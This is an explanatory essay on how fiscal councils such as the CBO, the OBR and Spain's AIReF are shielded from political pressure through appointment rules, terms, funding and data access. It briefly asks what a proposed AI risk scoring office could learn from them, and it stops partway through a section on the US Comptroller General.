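# How fiscal councils such as the CBO and the OBR are kept independent, and what an AI risk scoring office could take from them

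## What fiscal councils do and how they can be pressed

A fiscal council is a publicly funded, independent body that gives non-partisan analysis of public finances. Some councils estimate what a proposed law would cost, some forecast tax receipts and borrowing, and most check whether the government is keeping to its own budget rules. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, prefers the term "independent fiscal institution", and a council that works for a legislature is usually called a "parliamentary budget office".

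Belgium has had a fiscal council since 1936 and the Netherlands since 1945, but most are much younger. *Independent fiscal institutions* (Caldera Sánchez, Garda and colleagues, 2024), an OECD paper, counted forty in the organisation's member countries at the end of 2021. The number had risen considerably after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments ran large deficits and wanted to win back public trust. The case for a council is that a finance minister who wants to spend more or tax less gains from an optimistic forecast, while an outside forecaster does not. The paper also cites research on EU countries that found forecasts were more accurate and less optimistic where an independent council existed. The councils may not be the cause, since careful governments may be more likely to found them.

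### What a score is

A score is an independent office's official estimate of what a proposal will cost. The term comes from the US Congress, where the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) must estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves.

CBO's *H.R. 2102, Major Richard Star Act* shows how the office estimates the cost of a bill. Under US law, most military retirees who also draw disability compensation lose a dollar of retired pay for every dollar of compensation. The bill would end that offset for people who retired from the armed forces because of a disability. In September 2025, the largest group affected numbered about 255,000 people, who were losing about $1,650 a month on average, or roughly $5 billion a year in total. CBO assumed that the group would grow to 285,000 by 2036 and that the payments would rise with inflation, which brought the cost for this group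 to about $63 billion through 2036. Retirees with combat-related disabilities added $13 billion, and a change for people with at least 20 years of service added $2 billion, for a total of $78.1 billion.

CBO (2026) listed this score among 263 that it published in the first quarter of the year. Most go unnoticed, but Military Times' *How a $10 billion veterans bill became a $78 billion debate* (2026) reported that this one "transformed the conversation" about one of the most widely supported veterans' bills in Congress. The CBO had costed a 2023 bill of the same name at about $10 billion. Nearly all of the increase came from changes to the bill, which now covers far more people, and two added provisions account for $65 billion of the $68 billion gap. But a supporter who saw only the two totals might well have blamed the CBO.

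CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) describes the agency's scores as advisory, and the House and Senate Budget Committees, which enforce Congress's budget rules, may use them or not. The scores are influential because lawmakers, journalists and opponents all quote the same number.

### The CBO and the OBR

Congress created the CBO in 1974 so that it would no longer depend on budget figures from the President's staff. The office had 265 people in 2021 and about 270 at the start of 2026, most of them economists or policy analysts with advanced degrees. They publish about a thousand cost estimates a year. They also maintain a baseline, a ten-year projection of spending, revenue and debt that assumes current laws generally stay in place, and they measure each bill against it. For changes to the tax code, the law requires them to use figures from a separate congressional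 body, the Joint Committee on Taxation. The CBO makes no policy recommendations because, in its view, they involve value judgments that it should not make. Members of Congress are best placed to press the office, because they are its clients and also choose its director and vote on its budget.

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is much smaller, with 37 people in 2020, and is closer to the government. The Treasury set it up in 2010, and Parliament gave it a legal basis in the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*. A three-person committee, including the chair, runs it. At least twice each financial year, the OBR produces five-year forecasts of the economy and the public finances, which the government adopts as its official forecasts. Once a year it also judges whether the government is likely to meet its fiscal targets. The Act gives the office "complete discretion"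 over how it does this work and bars the Treasury from prescribing its forecasting methods. It also forbids the OBR to consider what any alternative policy would do, whereas the CBO routinely estimates the cost of rival options for whichever committee asks.

The OBR's forecast is the official one, so the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the UK finance minister, has to deal with any bad news in it. The latest *Economic and fiscal outlook*, from October 2026, cut the government's "headroom", the margin by which it is on course to meet its main budget rule, by more than £8 billion after the conflict in the Middle East. That left £15 billion, according to Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026). A Chancellor in that position has to raise taxes, cut spending plans or accept a smaller margin, and cannot use a more favourable Treasury forecast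 instead.

Few councils elsewhere have this role. The OECD economists Caldera Sánchez and colleagues found four that make official economic forecasts: the OBR, the Scottish Fiscal Commission, Belgium's Federal Planning Bureau and the Dutch CPB. They found that two of the four also make the official forecast of the public finances, while the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) lists all four as doing so, with the Scottish commission forecasting for the Scottish Government. On either count, the great majority of councils comment on somebody else's forecast or publish an alternative that ministers are free to ignore.

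Caldera Sánchez and colleagues sorted 41 councils into four types by function and staff size. Small fiscal councils, such as those of Ireland, Sweden and France, have fewer than ten staff and a board of about seven. They check whether the government is obeying its budget rules and make policy recommendations. Parliamentary budget offices, such as the CBO and its counterparts in Canada and Korea, tend to have a single head and more than fifty staff. They have an official duty to cost policies, and they make no recommendations. Medium-sized councils, such as Italy's, check compliance with budget rules and cost policies without an official role in costing, and most also make recommendations. The last type is the official forecasters, the four bodies above. These sizes are typical values, and some councils differ from them widely. The OBR, for example, has 37 staff, while its group typically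 has more than fifty.

### Ways to press an office

A politician who dislikes a score can dispute it in public, which is legitimate and often useful. The problems come from the other things politicians can do.

- Choose a pliant head. A director who owes the post to the governing party can soften the figures without anyone outside noticing. In Korea the Speaker of the National Assembly picks the chief of the budget office, who has no fixed term, and can dismiss the chief as well. The Assembly has since added a committee, with a say for both the ruling party and the opposition, that must approve the choice.
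- Leave the post empty. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned in December 2025 after outsiders gained early access to one of its reports. The Treasury took more than six months to propose a successor. Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, named the economist Jonathan Haskel on 23 June 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Imperial College professor nominated by Reeves as next OBR chair* (2026). The delay need not have been a tactic. From outside, though, a slow search and a deliberate vacancy are hard to tell apart.
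- Dismiss the head. Either House of Congress can remove the CBO's director by resolution, and the statute, U.S. Code's *2 U.S.C. § 601* (2023), lists no grounds that it would have to prove. In the UK the government needs the consent of the Treasury Committee to dismiss any of the three people who run the OBR.
- Cut the money. Caldera Sánchez and colleagues name Canada and Sweden as countries where politicians cut a council's budget or threatened to. Such cuts bite quickly, because a council spends most of its money on people. The CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, asked Congress for $76.3 million for fiscal year 2027 in his *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office’s Request for Appropriations*, and 85 percent of it was for pay and benefits.
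- Withhold information. Spanish public bodies refused several data requests from the country's fiscal council, AIReF, or answered them late, until the council filed a legal claim against the central government in 2016. An office can lose data without any hostility, too. In 2024 the US Department of Education began to take borrowers' incomes directly from the tax authority. That turned the figures into tax records, which the CBO has no legal right to see for this purpose, and Swagel has asked Congress to amend the law.
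- Bypass the office. A minister can announce a large measure before anybody has costed it. Since October 2024 UK law has required the Treasury to request an OBR report first. If it fails to, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and cost the measure anyway, unless the measure is a temporary response to an emergency.
- Abolish it. Congress did this to a sister body of the CBO, the Office of Technology Assessment, by ending its funding in 1995; two years later it struck that office's name out of the CBO's own statute. Hungary's governing majority came close to it in 2010, when it took away the money for its young council's staff.

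Legislators can bypass a fiscal council without silencing it by changing the baseline used to score a bill. In July 2025 the CBO estimated that President Trump's tax and spending law would add just under $3.4 trillion to deficits over a decade. The Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025) explained that this figure assumes the 2017 tax cuts would otherwise have expired, as the law then in force provided. The CBO also scored the bill on the assumption that those cuts would continue regardless, and by that measure the bill reduced deficits. It used this second baseline because a budget resolution, as CBO (2025) noted in the estimate, had given the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee authority to adjust the baseline. The $3.4 trillion estimate stayed public, but the Senate majority could use the more favorable one when applying its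 own rules.

Caldera Sánchez and colleagues add control over the work programme to the list. A politician who decides which questions an office may study has little need to dispute its findings. This kind of pressure, like late data or a long vacancy, attracts much less attention than a sacking.

### Formal and actual independence

Formal (de jure) independence is the protection written into law, while actual (de facto) independence is how freely an office works in practice. An office can have a lot of one and little of the other.

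Spain's fiscal council, AIReF, is well protected in law but poorly in practice. An organic law, which a government cannot easily amend, guarantees its independence, but the council still had to go to court for data. It also needs the Finance Ministry's approval to create new posts, even though fees from public bodies provide most of its money.

The CBO looks like the opposite case. Its director has almost no formal protection from Congress, and either House could have removed Swagel by resolution. Yet he was still director when he testified about the budget the spring after his office put the $3.4 trillion figure on a law that the majorities in both Houses had just passed. This is weak evidence, since it covers one director and one unwelcome score, and it does not show what protected him. Members of Congress may respect the office, may have feared the headlines, or may have had little reason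 to remove him once they could use a different baseline.

Researchers have tried to measure independence with an index drawing on the 22 principles for fiscal councils that the OECD Council adopted in February 2014. It scores councils on leadership, on legal and financial status, on operations, and on access to information and transparency. Official forecasters score highest on average, though scores vary widely within every type of council. When Caldera Sánchez and colleagues grouped the questions by stage in a council's life, average scores fell from the early stages, such as the founding law, to the later ones, where an office has to get its work to the public and to parliament by its own efforts. They interpret the early stages as mostly a matter of formal independence and the later ones as closer to actual independence. Because the index relies on survey answers about rules and published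 practice, it would not detect a head who trims a forecast after a telephone call from the ministry.

The same problem could arise outside public finance. Companies that develop advanced AI publish their own assessments of how dangerous their systems are, and, like a finance minister with a budget, they have an interest in the result. Some people have proposed an AI risk scoring office, a public body that would publish its own estimates of those risks. Its scores would sometimes be unwelcome to the developers, who hold most of the information it would need, or to the government, which would appoint its head and pay its staff. Which of the fiscal councils' protections would such an office need?

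## The case for a full set of safeguards: the OECD principles

One answer is that an office needs all the safeguards at once, because the ways of putting pressure on it are partly interchangeable. A minister who cannot dismiss the head can cut the budget, and one who cannot cut the budget can withhold data or leave the head's post empty when the term ends. If so, a single strong safeguard mostly changes which method a hostile government picks, and the law has to block all the methods at once. Spain's AIReF fits the argument. Its organic law left gaps over data and new posts, and it ran into trouble over both.

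The European Commission's economics department recommends a much shorter list of safeguards than the OECD does. In its slides *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2026), it advises governments to write a fiscal council's status into law and build in five safeguards: a nomination procedure, operational independence, freedom in recruiting, adequate and stable resources, and access to information.

### The 2014 Recommendation

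The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2014) sets out 22 principles under nine headings: local ownership, independence and non-partisanship, mandate, resources, relations with the legislature, access to information, transparency, communications and external evaluation. None is binding. Governments that have a fiscal council or are considering one should "take into account" the principles, and each country remains free not to have a council.

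Budget officials, including a group of council heads and deputy heads, worked on the principles for more than two years. They also drew on a study of councils in 18 countries, and von Trapp, Lienert and Wehner's *Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions and Case Studies* (2016) later presented the individual cases. The principles therefore record the experience of professionals with an interest in strong protection, and are not based on a comparison of councils that had the full set of safeguards with councils that had half of it.

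The most detailed principles concern the head of the council. The OECD wants governments to choose heads on merit and technical competence, without regard to party, and to spell out the qualifications, which should include competence in economics and public finances and familiarity with the budget process. The law should fix the length of a term and the number of terms a head may serve. Ideally the term should not follow the electoral cycle, so that an incoming government does not automatically get to pick a new head. The law should also set out the criteria and procedure for dismissal, so that a head can be removed only for cause, meaning on grounds that the law lists.

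The OECD recommends that the head have a paid and preferably full-time post, under strict conflict-of-interest rules. Those rules matter most for councils whose part-time members hold other jobs. The OECD accepts some exceptions to full-time leadership, such as in Sweden, where the council has less to do because it can use forecasts from another independent agency.

The OECD principles put little emphasis on a consent veto, the rule that a second body must agree to an appointment or dismissal. They mention a role for parliament's budget committee in both decisions, but only as one of four examples of how a council might answer to the legislature. The UK rule that a Chancellor needs the Treasury Committee's consent to dismiss the OBR's chair is therefore optional by OECD standards.

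Under the OECD principles, the head of a fiscal council should be free to hire and dismiss staff within ordinary labour law, and should recruit through open competition. Resources should match the mandate, and the government should publish the council's budget and treat it like those of other independent bodies, such as audit offices. The principles say only that multi-year funding "may further enhance" independence. The OECD took a firmer position ten years later. Its *Methodology for the Fiscal Advocacy Index*, which explains a scoring tool from 2024, says funding "should be multiannual in nature", preferably with direct approval from the legislature.

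The principles also favour keeping councils out of "normative policy-making responsibilities", to avoid even the appearance of taking sides. The wording is loose enough to accommodate the small councils of Ireland and Sweden, which do make recommendations.

The remaining protections concern access to information, publication and outside evaluation. The law should guarantee full and timely access to all relevant information, including the methods and assumptions behind the budget, and clearly define any restrictions. Where necessary, the council and the ministry can settle the details in a memorandum of understanding. The council should publish its reports in its own name, free of charge and with the underlying data and methods. It should formally fix the release dates of its main reports so that their timing does not appear to favour one party. Outsiders should also evaluate the council's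 work. This could take the form of reviews of selected papers, an annual assessment of the quality of its analysis, a permanent advisory panel or a review by a council in another country.

The OECD does not claim that a council fails if one of these safeguards is missing. It says the specific protections should depend on each country's legal framework, political system and culture, and it warns against artificially copying foreign models. It also ranks one safeguard above the rest, calling full transparency "the greatest protection" of a council's independence. The argument that a council needs every safeguard therefore goes further than the document its supporters would naturally cite.

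In 2022 the OECD reported that countries were widely applying the principles. Several had changed their rules to follow them more closely, and others had used them to design new councils. The OECD saw most progress on access to information and external evaluation. It had too little evidence to judge how well councils communicate or how much money a given mandate requires, and it plans to return to both questions in its next report, due in 2027. The lack of evidence on funding is a serious problem for the case for a full set of safeguards, because every list includes adequate resources but nobody can yet say what amount is adequate.

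Besides that general review, the OECD assessed ten individual councils against the principles between 2017 and 2021. Eight were national, including the OBR in 2020, and two were regional, in Scotland and the Australian state of Victoria.

### Counting safeguards: the independence index

An index allows a rough comparison of how many of the protections each council has. Lisa von Trapp and Scherie Nicol of the OECD built the first version in 2018, and Caldera Sánchez and colleagues updated it with survey data from 2020. It has four pillars, and the published description gives each of them four questions:

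- Leadership: whether the country appoints heads on merit, whether their term has a clear length, whether different branches of government take part in the appointment, and whether the post is paid.
- Legal and financial independence: whether a law of high rank founded the council, whether it has a separate budget, whether it has multi-year funding, and whether it controls its own recruitment within that budget.
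- Operational independence: whether the council makes policy recommendations, whether it sets its own work programme, whether its leaders work full-time, and whether it has its own website.
- Access to information and transparency: how many of its operational documents it publishes, whether its reports are public, whether it publishes its methods, and whether it has legal tools to obtain information.

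A pillar's score is the plain average of its questions, and the index is the plain average of the four pillars. The CBO can serve as an illustration for the legal and financial pillar, with each question treated as a simple yes or no. (The OECD's own scoring may be finer, so this is not the CBO's official result.)

| Question | The CBO's position | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Did a law of high rank found it? | Yes, an Act of Congress in 1974 | 1 |
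| Does it have a separate budget? | Yes, Congress votes it its own appropriation | 1 |
| Does it have multi-year funding? | No, it has to ask Congress for money every year | 0 |
| Does it control recruitment within its budget? | Yes, the director appoints the staff | 1 |

The CBO's average for the pillar is 0.75, and a quarter of that, 0.1875, counts toward an overall index that runs from 0 to 1. If Congress gave the CBO multi-year funding, the pillar would rise to 1 and the index by 0.0625. Each of the four pillars has four questions, so every question is worth one-sixteenth of the index, and a council would gain as much from getting its own website as from getting multi-year funding.

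The averaging is a bigger problem for anyone who believes in the package. A council that scores 0.75 in every pillar gets the same overall score as one with perfect marks in three pillars and zero in the legal and financial one. The second council has no founding law, no budget of its own, no money beyond the current year and no say over whom it hires, and a ministry could close it with a memo. Averaging lets strength in one pillar make up for weakness in another, which supporters of the package believe it cannot do. They would do better to look at each council's lowest pillar score.

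The index's leadership questions, as Caldera Sánchez and colleagues list them, don't cover dismissal, although the principles do. The CBO therefore loses no points for the rule that either House of Congress can remove its director without giving a reason. The original 2018 index may have covered dismissal, since another OECD update does. Casey (2024) rebuilt the index with 23 indicators in *From fiscal watchdogs to fiscal advocates*, a paper for a meeting of senior budget officials, and three of them touch on dismissal. A council gets credit if the law sets clear criteria for dismissing its leaders, if past dismissals followed those criteria, and if the legislature has a role in appointments or dismissals.

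The weights are odd here too. Clear criteria for dismissal are worth 0.025 out of a maximum of 1, less than a standalone website (0.05) or a memorandum of understanding on data (about 0.083). The question about the legislature also works poorly for an office like the CBO, which works for the legislature. On a plain reading, the CBO gets credit for Congress's power over its director, although that power is what leaves the director vulnerable.

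A council's formal rules can also make it look more independent than it is. Slovenia's fiscal council scores well on financial independence in the index by Caldera Sánchez and colleagues, but Casey points out that Slovenian law allows it no more than four expert staff. The OBR is near the top in every version of the index, yet it has to base its forecasts on the government's stated spending plans, even when its own economists find them implausibly low. Lithuania's budget monitors score well on operational independence because they sit inside the national audit office, but Caldera Sánchez and colleagues warn that this does not necessarily make them independent as a fiscal council.

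The data have their own bias, because most of the answers come from senior officials of the councils. The *Comparative IFI Dataset*, an academic alternative, avoids this bias by coding the legislation for 44 bodies in 39 countries. But it stops at the end of 2018, and statutes are even further from daily practice than survey answers are.

### Which councils score highest

Official forecasters score highest in the index of Caldera Sánchez and colleagues and lead in each of its four pillars. Their lead is largest on financial independence, where most other councils lack multi-year funding. The types of council hardly differ on access to information and transparency, so Caldera Sánchez and colleagues conclude that a council of any size can secure access. The reason for the forecasters' lead is unclear. A government that has to use a council's numbers may have more reason to settle its status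 properly, but the group has only four bodies in three countries, and something about those countries could explain the result equally well.

Casey grouped councils differently, by independence, breadth of analysis, communications and impact in the media. The group with the most impact, which includes the CBO, the OBR, the Dutch CPB and the Canadian, Irish and Spanish councils, averages 0.71 for independence. The next two groups average 0.68 and 0.66, but the top three groups score 0.59, 0.10 and 0.04 on media impact. Only the weakest group is clearly less independent, at 0.41. Independence seems to go with media impact up to a certain level, beyond which impact seems to depend on other things, such as size, age and how well the council deals with the press.

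Casey also found that some of the independence indicators correlate only weakly with one another. Countries evidently adopt some safeguards and not others, which should in principle make it possible to study which ones matter.

Research gives moderate support to the view that safeguards work as a package. Caldera Sánchez and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Debrun and Kinda for the International Monetary Fund, which linked better public finances only to well-designed councils. The features that mattered were independence in carrying out their functions, visibility in public debate, a mandate to monitor budget rules, and a part in producing or assessing official forecasts. Later work they cite links adequate resources, timely information, independence and media attention to better compliance with budget rules. These findings suggest that several factors matter together, but they do not show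 that one missing safeguard makes the others ineffective, and careful governments may again explain part of the link.

### Binding standards in the European Union

The EU has put some of this into law. The Council of the EU amended the 2011 rules on how member states run their budgets with *Council Directive (EU) 2024/1265* (2024). According to the preamble, the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's own spending, had urged a review of those rules in 2019 and asked the Commission to take international standards into account. The European network of fiscal councils also called in 2022 for minimum standards, including sufficient resources, timely information and safeguards against political pressure.

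The directive requires every member state to have a fiscal council with a basis in national law. The state must choose the council's members for their experience and competence, through transparent procedures, and the council may not take instructions from the government or anyone else. The state must also give the council adequate and stable resources and timely access to information, let it speak publicly, and have independent evaluators review it regularly. The directive gives the councils specific tasks, such as working on official forecasts and monitoring national budget rules. If a government does not follow certain assessments by its council, it must publicly explain why.

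The EU's approach differs from the OECD's in two main ways. The OECD lets each country decide whether to have a council, while EU members must have one, and the Commission can take a state to the EU's Court of Justice if it fails to write the directive into its law. The EU also has a more direct interest, because national councils help check whether governments keep to its limits on deficits and debt. The European Parliament's *Economic governance* (2024) lists the directive as one part of a package that rewrote those limits.

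The drawback of a binding text is that it stays general. Words such as "adequate" and "stable" leave a finance ministry a lot of discretion. The OECD goes into far more detail on the position of a council's head. The Commission's slide of five safeguards covers how people are appointed to a council but not how they can lose their positions.

The earlier EU directive, from 2011, required Spain to create an independent fiscal body, and AIReF opened within a few years. The council still had a legal fight over data.

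Member states had until 31 December 2025 to put the new standards into national law, according to the European Commission's interim report on the directive. *Independent Fiscal Institutions in the Revised Legal Framework State of Play* (Grevesmühl, 2025) compared national rules as of May 2024 with the directive. Most countries already met some provisions, but virtually all needed to act on others, especially the new ones. The Commission has since published fact sheets on the strengths and weaknesses of all 31 councils in the EU.

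### The principles in use: Northern Ireland

The OECD also applies its principles to individual bills. Northern Ireland already had a fiscal council when its Assembly took up a bill to give the council a legal basis. In September 2025 the OECD sent the Assembly's finance committee its comments, titled *Northern Ireland Fiscal Council Bill*. It judged the bill well aligned with ten of the principles, partially aligned with four and poorly aligned with seven.

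The OECD praised the bill for clearly defining the council's functions and reports, leaving the work programme to the council, giving it a legal right to government information, and requiring publication and periodic outside reviews. The bill also sets out terms of office and criteria for dismissal, though the OECD would have liked staggered appointments, with each new member in place before the old one leaves.

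The OECD's main criticisms were about the Department of Finance. The department would appoint the members, and the bill names no qualifications for them. Many other countries require a second body, such as the parliamentary budget committee, to approve the choice, and the OECD suggested that Northern Ireland do the same. The department would also have to approve the council's terms of employment for its staff, and the council's costs would be part of the department's budget. The OECD recommended giving the council a separate budget line and full control over its staffing. It also found smaller gaps. The bill has no procedure for requests from Assembly committees, no provision for dealing with the press or public, and no way to escalate a dispute over information.

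The bill's most serious faults all involve the department that prepares the budget the council has to assess. That department would choose the council's members, influence what their staff earn and control the council's money. A right to information is less useful to a council in that position, because a member who hopes for reappointment may not want to use it. This is the best argument for assessing safeguards together, since a count of ten, four and seven makes the bill look middling and its faults look scattered.

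The three figures add up to 21. The OECD did not mark the remaining principle, broad support across the political spectrum, because it could not apply it to the text of a bill.

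## The case for protecting the head: appointment and fixed terms

Supporters of a full set of safeguards treat the choice of the head as one of many protections. Others think it matters most, because the other protections only work if the head uses them, so whoever picks the head influences the office's numbers. A director who dislikes a report can leave it unfinished, whatever the law says about funding or data.

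The head has this influence because every score rests on assumptions on which competent economists could differ. The CBO's score of the Major Richard Star Act assumed that the largest group of affected veterans would grow. If the office had assumed no growth, its $63 billion estimate for that group would have been roughly $3 billion to $4 billion lower. A head who always picked the convenient assumption would break no rule, and outsiders would struggle to prove a pattern.

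Heads also have a lot of power inside their offices. The CBO's director appoints all the staff, sets their pay and duties, and chooses a deputy whom the director can remove at any time. At the OBR, the three members of the governing committee have to make the forecasts themselves and, according to the notes to the UK Parliament's 2011 Act, cannot delegate this work even to their own staff.

A head's power is limited. If Congress chose a CBO director to make a tax cut look good, that director would still have to use the Joint Committee on Taxation's revenue estimates. Heads also don't always help the party that picked them. A Republican Congress appointed Keith Hall in 2015, and in 2017 the CBO under him estimated that the House Republicans' health care bill would leave 23 million more people uninsured by 2026. This is a single case, but it is evidence against the simplest version of the view,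 in which the appointing party gets the scores it wants.

### Who chooses, and for how long

The table compares three fiscal councils with the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The GAO is included because its head, the Comptroller General, has the longest term of the four, and because President Trump's attempt to fill the post in late 2026 is the most recent hard test of an appointment procedure.

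| | CBO director | OBR chair | Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer | US Comptroller General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Speaker of the House and President pro tempore of the Senate | Chancellor | The government | The President |
| Who else has a say | Budget Committees recommend | Treasury Committee must consent | Both Houses of Parliament must approve | A commission of Congress recommends, and the Senate must confirm |
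| Term | 4 years | 5 years | 7 years | 15 years |
| Reappointment | No limit | Once | Up to 14 years in total | None |
| If nobody is ready to take over | The director may stay on, or the deputy acts | The other two members carry on | The government can name an interim officer for up to six months | An acting head whom the last one chose |

The U.S. Code's *§ 601. Establishment* requires the Speaker and the President pro tempore, by custom the majority party's longest-serving senator, to choose the CBO's director "without regard to political affiliation" and solely for fitness to do the job. No outside body checks whether they comply. The law does not require training in economics, although every director so far has had a background in economic or budget policy.

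By informal arrangement, the House and Senate Budget Committees take turns recommending a candidate, and the two leaders have always accepted the recommendation, according to press reports collected in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office* (2019). The chambers could disagree over whose turn it is, and the law would not settle the dispute.

The rule on political affiliation has never kept out people with a political past. Of the ten directors since 1975, at least eight had worked in a President's administration. Rudolph Penner had been chief economist at the White House budget office under President Ford, and Douglas Holtz-Eakin came to the CBO in 2003 from President Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, where he was chief economist. The CBO has kept its reputation despite these appointments, which suggests that a director's partisan background is not enough to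 spoil its estimates.

In the UK, the Chancellor appoints the OBR's chair and, after consulting the chair, the other two members of its Budget Responsibility Committee. All three need relevant knowledge or experience and the consent of the Treasury Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs. They serve fixed five-year terms, and nobody can serve more than two. The OBR also has at least two part-time members from outside. The Chancellor appoints them only from people the OBR has nominated, and they report each year on whether the office has had, in practice, the "complete discretion" the Act gives it.

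According to the Treasury Committee, George Osborne, the Chancellor who set up the OBR, gave MPs the veto because he wanted there to be "absolutely no doubt that this is an independent ...". But a Chancellor with a large majority in the Commons will usually face a committee with a friendly majority too, so the veto depends on MPs who are willing to embarrass their own side. In autumn 2026, seven of the Committee's eleven members belonged to Labour, the governing party.

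Canada strengthened protections that were weak at first. Its first budget officers worked inside the Library of Parliament, and the government appointed them for up to five years and could dismiss them at will. A 2017 reform made the officer a separate agent of Parliament with a seven-year term. The government still nominates the officer, but it must consult the party leaders in both Houses and then win a vote in each. When the governing party has a majority in the Commons, the vote there gives the office little protection. The longer term probably matters more, since seven years outlasts any single Parliament.

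### The two drafts of 1974

The CBO's appointment clause is a compromise between bills passed by the House and the Senate, which proposed quite different offices. A conference committee of members from both chambers merged the bills. Budget Counsel's *Congressional Budget Act of 1974* (1974) reproduces the committee's account of the differences.

The House wanted a Legislative Budget Office to serve as staff for the new Budget Committees and to help other members. The Speaker alone would have appointed the director, on the recommendation of the House Budget Committee. The director would have needed approval from both Budget Committee chairmen to hire staff, and from at least one of them to get information from a government department.

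The Senate wanted a Congressional Office of the Budget that served every committee and member. The Speaker and the President pro tempore would have appointed its director and deputy to six-year terms after consulting the Budget Committees, subject to approval by both chambers.

The final law kept the Senate bill's joint appointment but dropped the vote of approval. It cut the term to four years and let the director choose the deputy. It also dropped the chairmen's control over hiring and information, which would have left the director little more than a committee employee. The Senate's negotiators said they expected the President pro tempore to consult the majority and minority leaders before choosing, but the law does not require this, so the minority party has no formal say in who runs the CBO.

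The loss of the approval vote probably matters less than it seems. A party that controls both chambers could have won both votes anyway, and when each party controls one chamber, the joint appointment forces them to agree. The four-year term has had larger effects.

### The CBO's term and the election calendar

The CBO director's term expires on 3 January of the year before each presidential election, the same day a new Congress takes office, two months after the midterms. This timing protects the director from a new President, who never arrives just as the post becomes vacant. But it lets the party that has just won the midterms choose the director, and that change of power matters more because the CBO works for Congress. The director's term therefore follows the electoral cycle, which the OECD advises against.

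Phillip Swagel's term as CBO director ends on 3 January 2027, just as the Democrats take control of both chambers from the Republicans. The record suggests that they will want their own director. Five times before (1987, 1995, 2003, 2007 and 2015), the midterms gave both chambers to a party that had not held both just before the election, and each time a new director took over. In 2003 and 2007 the previous director had already left, but in 1995 and 2015 the incumbents were still in office, and the new majority replaced them within three months.

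The results have been more mixed when the midterms have left Congress divided. Douglas Elmendorf got another term in 2011, after the Republicans had won only the House. Swagel first became director in 2019, when the Democrats held the House and the Republicans the Senate, and he kept the job after the House changed hands again in 2023. Congress has been through all four combinations of party control since he took over. A head whom both parties had to accept seems more likely to keep the job after the next election.

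The Democratic leaders do not have to act in January. A director whose term has run out "may continue to serve until his successor is appointed", so Swagel can stay until they replace him. This clause prevents a gap but removes the security of a fixed term. Robert Reischauer's first term ended on 3 January 1991, and Congress did not announce his reappointment until 26 November. He served for almost eleven months without a term while politicians whose bills he was scoring decided whether to keep him. The leaders may just have been busy, but a director in that position still has a reason to avoid a fight.

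### Late nominations and empty posts

Appointment rules specify who chooses the head but rarely set a deadline. Those who choose can therefore delay until little time is left, and the OBR's search for a chair shows how this can weaken a veto.

The Treasury eventually nominated Jonathan Haskel, a former member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, to succeed Richard Hughes. The Treasury Committee questioned him on 15 July 2026 and published its consent the next day. It had previously asked for nominations at least four and a half months before a post falls vacant, to leave time to find someone else if MPs refused. The Committee got three weeks' notice of the hearing, according to Beyond the Vote's *Appointment of Professor Jonathan Haskel* (2026), which summarises the Committee's report.

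Nobody could have given four and a half months' notice of a sudden resignation, but the Treasury took nearly seven months over its part of the process. The Chancellor then hoped that MPs would finish theirs before the summer recess, so that the chair could be in place for the Budget. If the Committee had refused Haskel, the OBR might well have gone into the Budget without a chair, almost a year after losing the last one, and few committees would want the blame for that. The Committee complained that the Treasury "cannot take a leisurely approach" and then expect speed from MPs, and it warned that a future committee could ignore a request to hurry.

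The hearing was a reasonable test of independence. According to the transcript, the Treasury Committee's *Appointment of Professor Jonathan Haskel CBE* (2026), the chair asked Haskel whether anyone had tried to change his written answers and whether the government had approached him about the job. Haskel answered no to both and said he had seen the advertisement. He had belonged to the Labour party in Putney when he was about 20. Asked what he would do if a Chancellor cut the OBR's money or pressed him to change a forecast, he said "the nuclear option" would be to come back to the Committee.

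MPs also found that Haskel had less experience of fiscal forecasting than Hughes, and he agreed that it was not his comparative advantage. With him as chair, two of the three people responsible for the forecast would be former members of the Bank's interest-rate committee, and one MP asked whether the public finances would get less attention. Haskel pointed to Tom Josephs, the third member, and to the specialists on the staff. The Committee found him competent and independent. With more time it might have compared him with other candidates, but by law it can only accept or reject the one name the Chancellor sends.

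The OBR kept working while the post was empty, as the 2011 Act allows. The two remaining members, David Miles and Josephs, led the office, according to the government's press release *Chancellor Announces Jonathan Haskel as Preferred Chair* (2026), and its long-term report on fiscal risks came out in early July. The Treasury Committee had approved both members when they joined, so the Chancellor could not use the gap to install somebody MPs had not vetted.

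The CBO has had much longer gaps. After Penner left in April 1987, two acting directors ran the office in turn for nearly two years. The Congressional Research Service counted about three years under acting directors up to 2019, or roughly 7 percent of the office's life. A divided Congress tends to be slower to appoint a director. It took more than seven months in 1983 and five in 2019, compared with three months or less in most other years. But the longest gap, after Penner left, came when the Democrats controlled both chambers, so one party can apparently leave the post empty on its own.

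When the CBO's director leaves, the deputy, whom the director chose, becomes acting director. A vacancy is therefore much less useful to a hostile Congress, since the deputy is likely to run the office in the same way.

In Canada, the government chooses the interim officer when the post is vacant. Yves Giroux's seven-year term ended in September 2025 without a successor, and the government named Jason Jacques, a senior official in the office, as interim officer for six months. Annette Ryan was appointed to the full post in 2026. Jacques knew the work, but the arrangement was a poor one for anyone in the post, because an interim officer who wants the permanent job has a reason to go easy on the plans of the government that will fill it. The 2017 reform gave the officer a long term and required a parliamentary vote on the appointment, but the government avoided both for half a year by not filling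 the post on time.

### The Comptroller General and the Ueland nomination

The Comptroller General has the most elaborate formal protection of the four heads. When the post falls vacant, according to the GAO's *Comptroller General* page, a commission of ten members of Congress recommends at least three people to the President, who can ask for more names. The President then nominates someone, who serves a single 15-year term if confirmed by the Senate. This process has led to three appointments, those of Charles Bowsher in 1981, David Walker in 1998 and Gene Dodaro in 2010.

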